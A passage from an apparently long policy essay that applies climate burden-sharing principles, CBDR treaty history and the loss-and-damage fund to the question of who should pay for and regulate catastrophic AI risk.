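The puzzle about births does not arise with AI, because nearly all of today's shareholders were alive before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Their gains are also easier to find, at least when they come as profits or higher share prices. Norwegians would owe something through their oil fund. Strictly speaking, a Kenyan patient whose clinician made fewer mistakes with AI's help would also owe something, although Page would excuse countries that cannot meet their people's basic needs.

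The limit on payment is a bigger weakness for AI. After a catastrophe, the losses could easily exceed everything anyone had gained from the technology, so beneficiaries could hand over all their gains and still leave most of the damage unpaid. Unjust enrichment also requires an injustice, and before any disaster, AI profits count as unjust only if creating the risk was itself a wrong.

### Paying because one can

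Shue argues that the rich should pay more whether or not they have done anything wrong. He imagines three parties with incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year, who each give a third to a common cause. This leaves the first two with $6,000 and $2,000, but the third with $600, which is less than the $750 a person there needs to survive. Whether a rate is fair depends on what it leaves people with, so those with more should normally contribute at a higher rate.

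Caney argues that a rich country should pay even if it did nothing wrong and objects to paying, because someone innocent will bear the burden whatever happens. If the rich do not pay, the poor must, and if nobody acts, the victims suffer the harm. Of these groups, the rich have the least to complain about.

A harder objection is that the principle ignores how countries became rich. Page points out that Germany emitted about one and a half times as much per head as Australia from 1900 to 2004, going by 2007 populations, but Australians would pay slightly more because they were slightly richer. Caney deals with such cases by combining principles. Polluters who can afford it pay for what they caused. The wealthy cover the rest, including the emissions of the dead and the poor, and those whose wealth has an unjust history cover more of it. Page asks why causation should come first. His own scheme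 exempts some countries on the basis of wealth, divides the bill among the rest according to past emissions, and adjusts their shares for past benefits.

The ability-to-pay principle is easier to apply to AI than the others because it doesn't require estimating how much risk each party created. It gives Germany and Japan a good reason to help Malawi detect engineered pathogens. Shue would add that Malawi has no duty to assign its few officials to AI safety while many of its people lack food or clean water, unless richer states help with those needs too.

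As the main rule for AI, though, it would be odd to make people pay for dangers they did not create. Caney borrows Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a puddle, whom a passer-by must help even though he did not push her in. With AI, those who might cause the harm can still choose not to, and making others pay gives them no reason to hold back.

### Dividing a bill of 100

Three invented countries with equal populations face a bill of 100 for sea walls and flood defences. Arvia is rich and industrialised early. Belmar is just as rich but runs mostly on hydropower. Corra is poor.

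Of every 100 tonnes of gas, Arvia emitted 70 (40 before 1990), Belmar 20 (10 before 1990) and Corra 10 (all since 1990). Arvia received 60% of the economic gains from burning fuel, Belmar 30% through trade, and Corra 10%. Arvia and Belmar have the same amount of income left after meeting basic needs, and Corra has none left.

Suppose the same three countries now face a bill of 100 for testing AI models, monitoring them and preparing for engineered pandemics. Arvia hosts every frontier developer, and Belmar makes chips and uses AI heavily, so Arvia gets 55% of the gains, Belmar 40% and the third country 5%.

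| Principle | Emissions: Arvia / Belmar / Corra | AI: Arvia / Belmar / Corra |
|---|---|---|
| Polluter pays | 70 / 20 / 10 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Beneficiary pays | 60 / 30 / 10 | 55 / 40 / 5 |
| Ability to pay | 50 / 50 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| Caney's combination | 60 / 40 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |

For emissions in the last row, Arvia and Belmar first pay 30 and 10 for what they have emitted since 1990. As the two rich countries, they then split the remaining 60 equally (50 for older emissions and 10 for Corra's). This ignores Caney's allowance for a fair quota and his extra charge on unjustly acquired wealth, which would move some of Belmar's share to Arvia. For AI, nothing is left over because the developers are alive, informed and rich, so Caney's combination gives the same result as the polluter pays principle.

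Shue was pleased to find that different principles of fairness all place the burden on the rich industrial states. In the AI example, Corra should pay little or nothing under every principle, but Belmar owes either nothing or close to half, depending on the principle. Germany and Italy would be in roughly Belmar's position. As historical emitters, they have reason to resist the polluter pays principle on climate, but they would have reason to champion it on AI. The result also depends on counting only developers as the source of the risk. If chipmakers counted for a tenth of it, Belmar would owe 10.

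### Risk that never becomes harm

Arvia's AI bill paid for real inspectors and laboratories. But much of the AI harm that exposed countries complain about may never happen, whereas climate change has already raised sea levels. Page notes that responsibility for outcomes normally requires an identifiable victim whose harm someone can trace to a particular agent, and that a raised risk alone is not enough. On that view, Malawi would have no claim under the polluter pays principle until disaster struck. But Page also counts compensation for exposure to risk among the burdens of climate change, and Caney argues that it is wrong to knowingly let people suffer an injury in the hope of compensating them later.

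Philosophers of risk begin with simpler cases, such as a man who loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and she never finds out. Nearly everyone agrees that he wronged her, but philosophers disagree about why. Claire Finkelstein argued in 2003 that exposure to risk is itself a harm, because people have an interest in a lower chance of injury. Stephen Perry denies this, because the stranger's life went exactly as it would have otherwise. John Oberdiek compares the risk to a trap on a path that someone happens not to take. She isn't injured, but she has lost a safe route. Others say the man wronged the stranger by having power over her, since for a moment her survival depended on the decision of someone she could not control.

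The last account fits AI best. A few companies and two governments decide how much danger everyone will face, and nobody in Malawi can stop them. People there have grounds for complaint even if the companies mean well and nothing ever goes wrong. Money alone would probably not settle the complaint, because the same companies and governments would still decide how much danger everyone faces.

A right against all risk would make ordinary life impossible, because everyone who drives a car or lights a gas stove exposes other people to a small chance of death. Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that people have a right not to face risks from others, but that this right is overridden when the risk is part of a fair social practice that works to their advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger each other but all benefit from using the roads.

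The legal scholar George Fletcher made a similar distinction in 1972. Two pilots whose planes collide in mid-air have exposed each other to much the same danger, but when a plane falls on a house, the people inside had not put the pilot in similar danger. With AI, the United States and China are roughly like the two pilots, and Malawi is like the people in the house. If so, developer countries may owe each other little for the risk but still owe a great deal to exposed countries.

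The size of the risk also matters. A stove might have a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a neighbour, whereas a 1% chance of killing everyone alive amounts to more than 80 million deaths on average.

### Consent, compensation and shared benefits

Surgeons may perform dangerous operations on patients who consent. Consent counts only if the patient understands the risk and can refuse it, and people exposed to AI risk generally cannot refuse. Staying where they are does not amount to consent either. David Hume argued in 1748 that people do not consent to a government just by remaining in the country. He compared them to a man carried onto a ship asleep, who does not accept the captain's authority by staying aboard when he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

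Governments accept some risks on their citizens' behalf, for example when they license nuclear plants, and they could do the same for AI by treaty. But one government cannot consent for another, and none can easily consent for people not yet born.

Where actual consent is impossible, many philosophers ask whether each person would have good reason to agree. A vaccine that kills one person in a million and saves one in a thousand improves everyone's prospects beforehand, including those of the person it will kill. AI could pass the same test if it cured enough diseases. But each person's expected gain must exceed the chance of disaster multiplied by what that person would lose, so large gains for people in California cannot make up for worse prospects for people in Malawi.

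Sharing the benefits could change the result. Judging by pay in dangerous jobs, compensation for a 1.5% risk of death would be 1.5 years' income, or 3.75% of income a year for forty years. Under the IMF's higher projection, low-income countries would gain only 2.7%. Developer countries could close the gap with transfers worth about 1% of low-income countries' income. These countries together produce well under $1 trillion a year, so the transfers would cost less than $10 billion a year, which is small compared with what the largest American companies are spending on AI infrastructure.

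The sum is small mainly because the people at risk are poor. The calculation values each life at about a hundred years of that person's income, so endangering a Malawian costs roughly a hundredth as much as endangering an American. If their lives were valued at the American rate, the sum for the same risk would be tens of trillions of dollars. Shue holds that all people are entitled to equal respect, which is difficult to reconcile with valuing their lives by income.

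Payment in advance, if set at the average loss, would also leave a country unable to cover a global disaster. A 1% chance of losing 10,000 is an average loss of 100, and an insurer with thousands of separate risks like this can charge 100 for each and pay every claim. A country that received 100 for bearing a single global risk would probably lose nothing, but if the disaster happened, it would have only 100 to cover a loss of 10,000. If the loss were extinction, nobody would be left to compensate. Money for better testing or faster vaccines is more useful to exposed countries because it lowers the chance of the loss. They would still have reason to want a say in how much risk remains, since the man with the revolver could not have made his shot acceptable by leaving cash on the bedside table.

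## Common but differentiated responsibilities in climate treaties and in AI rules

Governments have never agreed on a moral principle for dividing the burden of addressing climate change. In 1992 they instead adopted the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" (CBDR), meaning that every state has a duty to protect the climate but some owe more than others. States could accept this while disagreeing about which of them owe more and why. They still disagree about both, and would face the same two questions if they tried to divide duties over AI.

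### From Rio to Kyoto

Common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) first appeared in Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration, a non-binding text from the Earth Summit of June 1992. The principle bases these responsibilities on states' "different contributions to global environmental degradation". In it, developed countries acknowledge a particular responsibility because of the pressure their societies put on the environment and the technology and money they have.

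Governments were more careful with the UNFCCC, which is a binding treaty. In Article 3 they added "respective capabilities" and concluded that developed countries should take the lead, but did not mention who had caused the damage. *Untangling the Gordian knot* (Rajamani, 2026) follows these choices through three decades of negotiation. The preamble records that the largest share of emissions came from developed countries, but negotiators deliberately avoided linking that fact to responsibility. The United States also proposed amendments to make the principle guidance instead of law and to keep it from applying beyond the treaty.

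Annex I of the convention lists the countries treated as developed, which are the 1992 members of the OECD, a group of rich economies, and the industrial states of the former Soviet bloc. Annex II lists the countries that must provide money and leaves out the ex-communist ones. Governments put themselves on the lists, without a formula based on income or emissions, and any unlisted country counted as developing. The parties could change the lists later, but only with the approval of the country concerned.

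The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 applied this division by setting binding targets for developed countries, which together would bring their emissions about 5% below the 1990 level in the years 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets. This was easy to defend at the time because the average person in China emitted about a seventh as much carbon dioxide as the average American.

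In July 1997, before negotiators met in Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The Byrd-Hagel resolution opposed any treaty that set new limits for developed countries unless developing countries accepted scheduled commitments in the same period. It also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, where ratification takes a two-thirds majority, and President George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001.

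Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, an essay on what AI summits can learn from climate talks, blames negotiators for being too optimistic about what American politicians would ratify. That seems fair, since 95 senators had already told them the Senate's condition. But China or India would have found that condition very hard to accept, so negotiators who understood American politics better might have produced no protocol at all.

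### China's growth and the Paris Agreement

In 1992 China released about 2.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, roughly half as much as the United States. It overtook the United States in about 2006 and now releases more than twice as much. China accounts for roughly three-fifths of the growth in the world's fossil emissions since 1992 and has remained outside Annex I throughout.

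The lists also became outdated for other countries. South Korea, Singapore and Qatar are all outside Annex I, though they are far richer than Ukraine, which is on it. Turkey, by contrast, was on both lists in 1992 because it was an OECD member, and it stayed out of the convention until 2004, after the other parties had agreed to take it off the list of countries that pay. A country that gained from being off a list had reason to stay off, and nobody could add it without its approval. American politicians still resent the result. In 2023 the House of Representatives unanimously passed a bill called the "PRC Is Not a Developing Country Act", as Perlo recalls.

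By 2011 governments disagreed so much about CBDR that they left it out of the mandate for a new treaty. It came back at the 2014 Lima conference with the words "in the light of different national circumstances" added, shortly after a joint statement by the United States and China. Article 2.2 of the Paris Agreement contains the same words. China and India could argue that the addition changed nothing, because capabilities had always varied, while the United States could argue that a country's duties would now grow with its economy.

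The Paris Agreement has no annexes and does not define "developed" or "developing". Each country writes its own pledge and explains why it is fair. This arrangement brought the United States and China under one treaty on emissions, which Kyoto had failed to do. However, Rajamani finds the countries' explanations largely self-serving, and no official body compares a country's pledge with its fair share, because the review held every five years covers only the world's collective progress.

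### Blame for the past or capacity to act

Common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) can be read as following either the polluter pays principle or ability to pay. In 1992 both readings assigned the most responsibility to the same countries, which made the phrase easier to agree on. The two readings now give different results for some countries. Qatar is wealthy but has a small share of past emissions, while Ukraine has little money but inherited a large share from the Soviet era. China ranks high on total past emissions but much lower per person.

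In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that burdens should reflect both states' historical and current emissions and their present capabilities and circumstances. The court noted that developed countries produced 57% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, and the least developed countries 0.4%. Rajamani, who was counsel for Vanuatu in the case, considers the inclusion of historical emissions a significant advance because states had never negotiated an agreement to include them. The words "historical responsibility" appear only once in decisions under the climate treaties, in a 2010 text that the Mexican chair presented in the final hours of the talks on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

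The court also held that a state's status as developed or developing is "not static". It described a spectrum whose middle includes countries that have grown a great deal since 1992, emit heavily and have the means to act. Xue Hanqin, the Chinese judge, objected that the court gave no criteria for this middle group, which would contain 110 countries, compared with 40 developed and 44 least developed ones. Rajamani agrees that the criteria are missing but answers that no category in the climate treaties has ever had any. Judges Bhandari and Cleveland warned that differentiation is not a "get-out-of-jail card".

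The opinion may have only a modest practical effect. The court considers that the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) creates no new obligations and only helps to interpret existing ones, and under the Paris Agreement each country still decides whether it belongs in the middle group.

### The equity dispute at COP31

The dispute intensified again at COP31, the climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, where India repeated its demand for finance from rich states, as Banerji (2026) reported in *COP31*. A year earlier, the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a negotiating group that includes China, India and Saudi Arabia, had insisted that Article 9.1 of the Paris Agreement legally obliges rich states to provide money. The group also cautioned against changing the agreement's design, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 11 November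 2025* (2025).

Turkey and Australia, which jointly led COP31, proposed the Antalya Pact, a summary of the conference's political goals. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) describes a draft that reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal and set a target for electricity to supply 35% of the world's final energy use by 2035. The draft did not call for a transition away from fossil fuels. At least 32 countries rejected it, including the EU, the UK and some climate-vulnerable states, according to Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026). Panama and the Marshall Islands were among them. The EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, walked out as the Saudi delegation began to speak (Das, 2026, *It's a shame*).

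Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that many developing countries criticized the lack of progress on finance, including the failure to decide on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation. Countries pledged about $50 million to the UN's Adaptation Fund, which needs at least $1.2 billion for 2026 to 2029, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026).

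Observers disagree about who was to blame. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, accuse the EU of threatening to walk out unless it got the wording it wanted on fossil fuels. They say that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance. Their account, written for the advocacy group Third World Network, relies heavily on unnamed sources. Others blamed oil producers, and Saudi Arabia and Russia did object to a separate decision on cutting emissions. Island states and the least developed countries had members on both sides, so the dispute was not simply between rich and poor countries. The Marshall Islands, for example, needs other countries to burn less oil and rich countries to provide money.

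The conference still adopted decisions on many other items, including finance and adaptation. But the pact needed consensus, so countries that wanted stronger language on fossil fuels and countries that wanted more money could each block it. An AI treaty that put safety rules and access to technology into a single consensus text could stall in the same way.

### Proposals for sharing duties over AI

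Some proposals that mention both CBDR and AI are about AI's carbon emissions. Ray (2022), in *Common but Different Futures*, summarises a paper on AI's electricity use and who should be responsible for the resulting emissions. At the time, the United States had 39.5% of the data-centre zones run by four large cloud companies. Ray recommends better local data, consistent standards for AI-related emissions and an overhaul of CBDR. These recommendations require little new theory, because data centres add to the same emissions that the climate treaties already cover.

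*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, applies a similar principle to the dangers of AI itself. The report, led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, recommends sharing responsibility according to each country's "development level, technological capacity, and governance foundation". Leading developers would have to assess and manage the risks of frontier models, and affected parties would have the right to supervise them. According to the report, developing countries now bear heavy compliance costs and have hardly any influence over decisions.

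These criteria conflict over China, the case that matters most. China ranks with the United States at the top in technological capacity, but it could claim lighter duties based on its development level, as it does on climate. Unless states first agree on what to measure, they could sign such a formula in good faith and then argue for decades about where China belongs.

### Computing power, capability, revenue or nationality

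Suppose states want frontier developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release, protect them from theft and report serious accidents, and also need someone to pay for inspectors and shared laboratories. States could assign these duties by the computing power used to train a model, the model's abilities, the developer's revenue or the developer's home country. The table applies each measure to four invented developers. The first three have models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

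| Developer | Over 10²⁶ operations in training | Dangerous abilities | Revenue over $500 million | Home country in Annex I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large American laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese laboratory that gives its model away | No | Yes | No | No |
| Small Kenyan firm that adapts a free model for biology | No | Yes | No | No |
| German retailer with a customer chatbot | No | No | Yes | Yes |

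Only a test of abilities identifies the three dangerous models and exempts the retailer. The climate list would burden the retailer and miss two of the dangerous models. The example is deliberately awkward, and in practice the models trained with the most computing power are usually among the most capable, but laws also have to cover the exceptions.

Computing power has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common rule of thumb is

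*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) and *D* is the number of word fragments it is trained on. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 8.3 trillion fragments, needs about 10²⁵ operations. Above that level, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶.

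A fixed computing threshold will go out of date, though, because developers keep finding ways to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is less than half the EU threshold. Annex I also went out of date, but because countries outside it grew.

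Capability is closer to what people fear, but testing for it is expensive, and a developer may discover a dangerous ability only after release. Computing power can therefore trigger testing, with the results deciding which safety duties apply. Anyone who substantially modifies a model already known to be dangerous should have to test it again, however little computing power they use, because otherwise the Kenyan firm would be exempt.

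Revenue is a better measure of a developer's ability to pay than of the danger it poses, because a free model earns little and can do as much damage as a paid one. California's law places the heaviest duties on developers with high revenue, which spares small firms much paperwork but leaves a gap if one of them builds something dangerous. An international scheme could fund inspectors through a levy on developers' AI revenue, with contributions from rich states that host no developer.

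Nationality is the measure closest to the climate annexes, and the easiest to evade. An American company can train a model in the Gulf, employ researchers in London and sell access in Brazil. If its duties depended on where it had its headquarters, it could relocate to avoid them. Nationality is still useful for deciding which government enforces the rules, provided that the countries where the model is trained and sold can also act.

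The scheme would therefore need two lists. The first would cover models subject to strict safety duties and would have to change quickly. A technical body could review the thresholds every six months and add a model based on its test results. The developer could appeal but would have to follow the rules in the meantime, and neither it nor its government could block the listing. The European Commission already has similar powers within the EU, where it can adjust the computing threshold and designate individual models. The United States and China would find it much harder to give such powers to an international body.

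The second list, which sets who pays, could change more slowly. The UN's regular budget offers a better model than Annex I. Every three years, member states revise their shares using a formula based on national income, with reductions for poor and indebted countries and a ceiling for the largest payer. China's share rose from about 1% in 2000 to 20% in 2025, while its place in the climate convention stayed the same.

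### One exempt developer

A serious objection to any AI version of CBDR is that exemptions are far more dangerous for AI than for climate. If countries with 60% of the world's emissions cut them by half and the rest keep theirs the same, the total still falls by 30%. Some factories may move to the exempt countries, which is partly why the EU charges importers for the carbon in certain goods, though developing countries object to the charge. Even so, climate exemptions mostly slow progress, whereas one unsafe AI developer could cause the harm that all the others took care to prevent.

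Suppose that ten developers follow strict rules, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. An eleventh is exempt and has a 2% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.999¹⁰ × 0.98 ≈ 3.0%.

If the ten careful developers halved their own risk, the total would fall only to 2.5%. Bringing the eleventh up to the common standard would reduce it to 1.1%. The numbers are invented, but whenever one developer accounts for most of the danger, bringing that developer up to the standard reduces the total more than halving everyone else's risk.

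AI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course on AI risk, says that a minority of influential decision makers may be enough to cause a catastrophe, perhaps even a single one with good intentions. The World Internet Conference report calls this the "barrel effect", after the barrel that holds water only up to its shortest stave, and warns that a regulatory gap in any country could become a global risk. That warning is hard to reconcile with lighter safety duties for less developed countries, unless the lighter duties apply only to weaker systems.

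The objection to exemptions has limits. Countries that start late are usually behind the frontier, so by the time they can build a dangerous system, others may have found defences against it. An exempt country with no AI developers adds no risk at first. But the exemption would attract developers that wanted to avoid the rules, much as shipowners register vessels in countries with lax standards. And a model that equals last year's best could be very dangerous if its developer had removed the safeguards.

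Exempting countries from AI rules would also be politically difficult. The US Senate would not bind American power stations while China's went free, and it is unlikely to accept such terms for American AI laboratories. Beijing would be just as unlikely to accept an exemption for American companies. Perlo notes that the dispute over China's climate status never involved security fears as intense as those in the AI race. Exempting weak models such as spelling checkers from strict rules makes sense because they endanger nobody, but powerful models should not be exempted based on where their developers live.

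### Equal safety duties and unequal bills

Much of CBDR still applies despite the objection, because states can be held to the same standard of care while contributing different amounts of money. Any developer of a sufficiently dangerous model would face the same rules in every country. Rich countries and large companies would pay most of the cost, and poorer countries would get technical help and access to the benefits.

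Air travel already works somewhat like this. The UN's aviation agency sets safety standards that apply to Chad as well as France, audits governments' oversight and helps those that struggle to meet the standards. Governments can notify the agency where their rules differ, but the agency has no separate, lower standard for aircraft from developing countries, and passengers would be unlikely to want one.

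*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes an AI treaty that could accommodate common but differentiated responsibilities. Its safety protocol would leave low-risk AI alone and require licences for riskier systems. Only a joint international laboratory could build very high-risk systems, and nobody could build extreme-risk systems until adequate safeguards existed. A core group of states could adopt the protocol first, but it should eventually apply to every country. Separate protocols could cover access to AI and the sharing of its benefits. The paper argues that states are more likely to agree to share gains, and to keep that promise, if they commit before the gains arrive.

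Separating the protocols would prevent a dispute over money from blocking the safety rules, as it might in a single text like the Antalya Pact. But rich states could then sign the safety protocol and neglect the other two. Exposed countries could guard against this by making the safety protocol take effect only once enough states had paid into a fund for testing and access, although that would bring back some of the risk of delay.

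Each state could have some freedom in how it meets the common standard. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law already requires every state to assess the risks of AI and create rules that protect people's lives, but lets each state choose how. That freedom could reopen the gap that uniform duties are meant to close. One remedy, surveyed in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), is an international body that certifies national regulators. Each country could then choose its own methods, as long as that body agreed that they worked.

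Many governments would need help to qualify. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found an average score of 55 in developed countries and 27 in developing ones. The index also covers matters such as labour rights, so it only roughly indicates whether a government could supervise a frontier laboratory. Few developing countries need to do that now. Most would benefit more from people who can investigate an accident, check a foreign company's test results or respond to an attack that used AI.

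Uniform rules also take a larger share of small developers' budgets. If safety tests cost $5 million, a developer with a budget of $5 billion spends 0.1% of it on them, while one with $25 million spends 20%. A fund could pay whatever exceeds 1% of a developer's budget, so the smaller one would pay $250,000. But cash subsidies might encourage more companies to build dangerous models, so free testing at a shared public laboratory would probably be better.

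Latecomers may still reasonably suspect that the leaders, who built their own systems before any rules existed, are using safety to protect their position. A licence that only three companies could obtain would create a monopoly, whatever its purpose. Published criteria and judges from countries exposed to the risk would help, but a rule that stopped everyone from building extremely dangerous systems would still leave today's leaders ahead.

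Developer countries could offer access to frontier models and help with testing in return for safety rules that apply everywhere. There are signs that such a bargain is possible. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva security institute GCSP, finds that the major powers are beginning to agree on the most catastrophic dangers. China and the United Arab Emirates have both published frameworks for managing frontier risks. India and many other countries in the Global South care more about who gets access to frontier models, and on what terms.

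Developing countries would have reason to ask for payment in advance. In 2009 rich states promised them $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020 but did not reach that sum until 2022.

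## The loss-and-damage fund and what an AI fund could compensate

In December 1991, while governments were drafting the UNFCCC, small island states asked industrial countries to commit money for loss and damage, meaning climate harm that countries did not or could not avoid by cutting emissions or adapting. Most of that harm had not happened yet. Governments agreed to create a fund for it in 2022, but the fund had paid nothing to any country by early December 2026. An AI fund would face many of the same difficulties, although older industries have found ways around some of them.

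### The 1991 insurance pool

Vanuatu submitted *An Insurance mechanism for the consequences of sea level rise* (1991) on behalf of AOSIS, the negotiating group of small island states. The paper describes a pool that industrial countries would have had to pay into, to compensate small islands and low-lying coastal developing countries for losses from rising seas. A separate climate fund would have paid for sea walls and other protection, so the pool was mainly for losses that protection didn't prevent.

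AOSIS borrowed the contribution formula from nuclear law. In the Brussels Supplementary Convention of 1963, a group of Western European states agreed to share the cost of any nuclear accident too large for the reactor's operator and its home country. They divided the shared part half by national income and half by the thermal power of each country's reactors. AOSIS kept the income half and replaced reactor power with carbon dioxide emissions. A country would pay

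*pG* × ½(*Gᵢ*/*G* + *Eᵢ*/*E*),

where *Gᵢ* and *Eᵢ* are its gross national product and emissions, *G* and *E* are the totals for all the industrial countries, and *p* is an agreed percentage.

In 1990 the United States had about a third of the combined income of the 24 countries then in the OECD and about 48% of their fossil carbon dioxide emissions, so its share of the contributions would have been about 40%. AOSIS left negotiators to decide what percentage of the group's income the pool would collect. At 0.1% of roughly $18 trillion, the pool would have received $18 billion, including about $7.3 billion from the United States. Japan had 17% of the income but 11% of the emissions, and would have paid about $2.5 billion.

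The formula would have given industrial countries only a weak incentive to cut emissions, although AOSIS argued that it would encourage cuts and the United Nations University repeats that argument. In this example, the United States would have saved about $236 million by cutting its emissions by 10%, or less than 50 cents for each tonne cut. If every industrial country had cut by 10%, their shares would have stayed the same and none would have saved anything, unless slower sea-level rise postponed the payments.

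Under the plan, contributions would start at least ten years after the convention came into force, and only once the sea had risen by an agreed amount or at an agreed rate. A country could claim only after both the global and the local sea level had passed set thresholds and a further year had gone by. AOSIS thought that claims might not arise for several decades. A contribution invested at 5% a year above inflation would be worth 4.3 times as much in real terms after thirty years, and seven times as much after forty.

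The thresholds also made claims easier to prove. AOSIS acknowledged that nobody could yet show conclusively that warming had caused a particular hurricane, so it tied claims to sea level, which tide gauges measure. Claimants would not have had to show whose emissions had raised the sea level.

Market prices would have undervalued many of the losses. An island with a tiny economy might be worth little to an insurer, but its people could lose their homeland and perhaps the resources of the sea for 200 miles around. AOSIS wanted the pool to count such losses too. If valid claims exceeded the money available, each country would receive a fair share of its claim. The pool's managers could reduce a payment for damage that a country could reasonably have prevented, but they would have to consider whether it could have afforded to prevent it.

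The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Consolidated Working Document* (19 December 1991) encloses the whole plan in square brackets, which mark text that negotiators have not agreed on. The finished convention mentions insurance only briefly, among the actions governments should consider.

### From Warsaw to Dubai

Countries set up the Warsaw International Mechanism for loss and damage at the climate conference in Warsaw in November 2013. Typhoon Haiyan had killed more than 6,000 people in the Philippines days before the talks began. The mechanism collects knowledge about loss and damage, coordinates the organisations that work on it and encourages support for affected countries, but it has no money to give them. Climate Funds Update (2026) reports that later reviews of the mechanism acknowledged the need for finance but produced only a network for technical advice. That network took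 on its first case in 2025, in Vanuatu.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 deals with loss and damage in Article 8, separately from adaptation, as island states had wanted. In return, rich countries insisted on a sentence in the accompanying decision stating that Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". The exclusion covers only Article 8, and several Pacific island states declared when they joined the agreement that they were giving up no rights under other international law, which meant they could still go to court.

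At the 2022 climate conference in Sharm el-Sheikh, a few months after floods in Pakistan affected 33 million people, governments agreed to create the fund. A 24-member committee then spent a year designing it. Rich countries wanted the fund to concentrate on a few neglected problems, such as relocating communities, in the most vulnerable countries. Developing countries wanted it to cover all developing countries and to pay for everything from emergency response to reconstruction. The compromise lists examples of what the fund may support and leaves most choices to its board.

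On the first day of the 2023 conference in Dubai, governments formally launched the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage (FRLD). Their decision describes the fund as a matter of cooperation and again rules out liability and compensation. It urges developed countries to provide support but does not require anyone to contribute.

### What the fund has and what it has paid

Developing countries hold 14 of the 26 seats on the FRLD's board, but a simple majority can't pass decisions. The board decides by consensus, or by a four-fifths vote if consensus fails. The World Bank manages the money and hosts the staff for the first four years. Rich countries said this arrangement would get the fund working sooner, while developing countries feared it would make the fund less accountable under the climate treaties.

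The World Bank's role has caused some delay. *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction over World Bank Role* (Hong, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the board could not agree on how to start a programme that helps countries prepare for loss and damage. If the Bank signed the grants, the board would first have to confirm, through a process the Bank found satisfactory, that each recipient's financial safeguards matched those of a development bank. South Africa's member proposed that the board's co-chairs sign instead, and European members objected.

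The fund's first call for requests ran from 15 December 2025 to 15 June 2026. It offered $250 million in grants of $5 million to $20 million each, with at least half for small islands and the least developed countries, according to a UNFCCC presentation. Countries sent in 176 requests. The table compares the requests with the fund's resources. It uses the World Bank's accounts, as reported in Palmuu's *Loss & Damage Fund* (2026), and an estimate of need by developing-country board members, from Scoop's *Developing Countries Decry "Problematic" Loss And Damage Finance Gap*.

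| | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Estimated need for economic damage alone, 2025 | about 395,000 |
| Requests under the first call | 2,800 |
| Total pledges since 2023 | 822 |
| Resources in hand, 7 July 2026 | 474 |
| Set aside for requests by July 2026 | 342 |
| Provisionally set aside for Nepal, October 2026 | 21.6 |
| Paid to any country | 0 |

All the pledges together would cover less than one day of the estimated need of $395 billion a year. Such estimates are rough, partly because a flood's cost depends on building standards as well as the climate. Another estimate cited by Climate Funds Update ranges from $447 billion to $894 billion a year by 2030. Even if the true need were a tenth of $395 billion a year, it would be 48 times the pledges.

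Contributors had not yet signed agreements for $197 million of their pledges, and had signed for another $128 million but not yet paid it. Most of the pledges date from the Dubai conference, and new ones over the following two years came to only about $144 million. Down To Earth's *Global loss and damage fund may dry up by 2027* reports that 200 organisations have asked the board to aim for $50 billion a year from 2027 and $400 billion by 2035. The fund's co-chairs have warned that it could run out of money by the end of 2027.

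By July the fund's staff had finished processing four requests, worth $77.4 million, from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti. The board did not consider them. It asked for a more varied first package and moved its next meeting from October to 15–18 December 2026, so the fund had approved no grants by the start of December. Hong reports that board members from developed countries had wanted to wait longer.

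The United States pledged $17.5 million to the fund in Dubai, about 2% of all pledges. Its share under the 1991 formula would have been 40%. The Trump administration gave up the country's seat on the fund's board in March 2025 and withdrew the country from the Paris Agreement in January 2026. Contributions to the fund had always been voluntary, so neither step cancelled a debt.

### The Nepal floods and the wording at COP31

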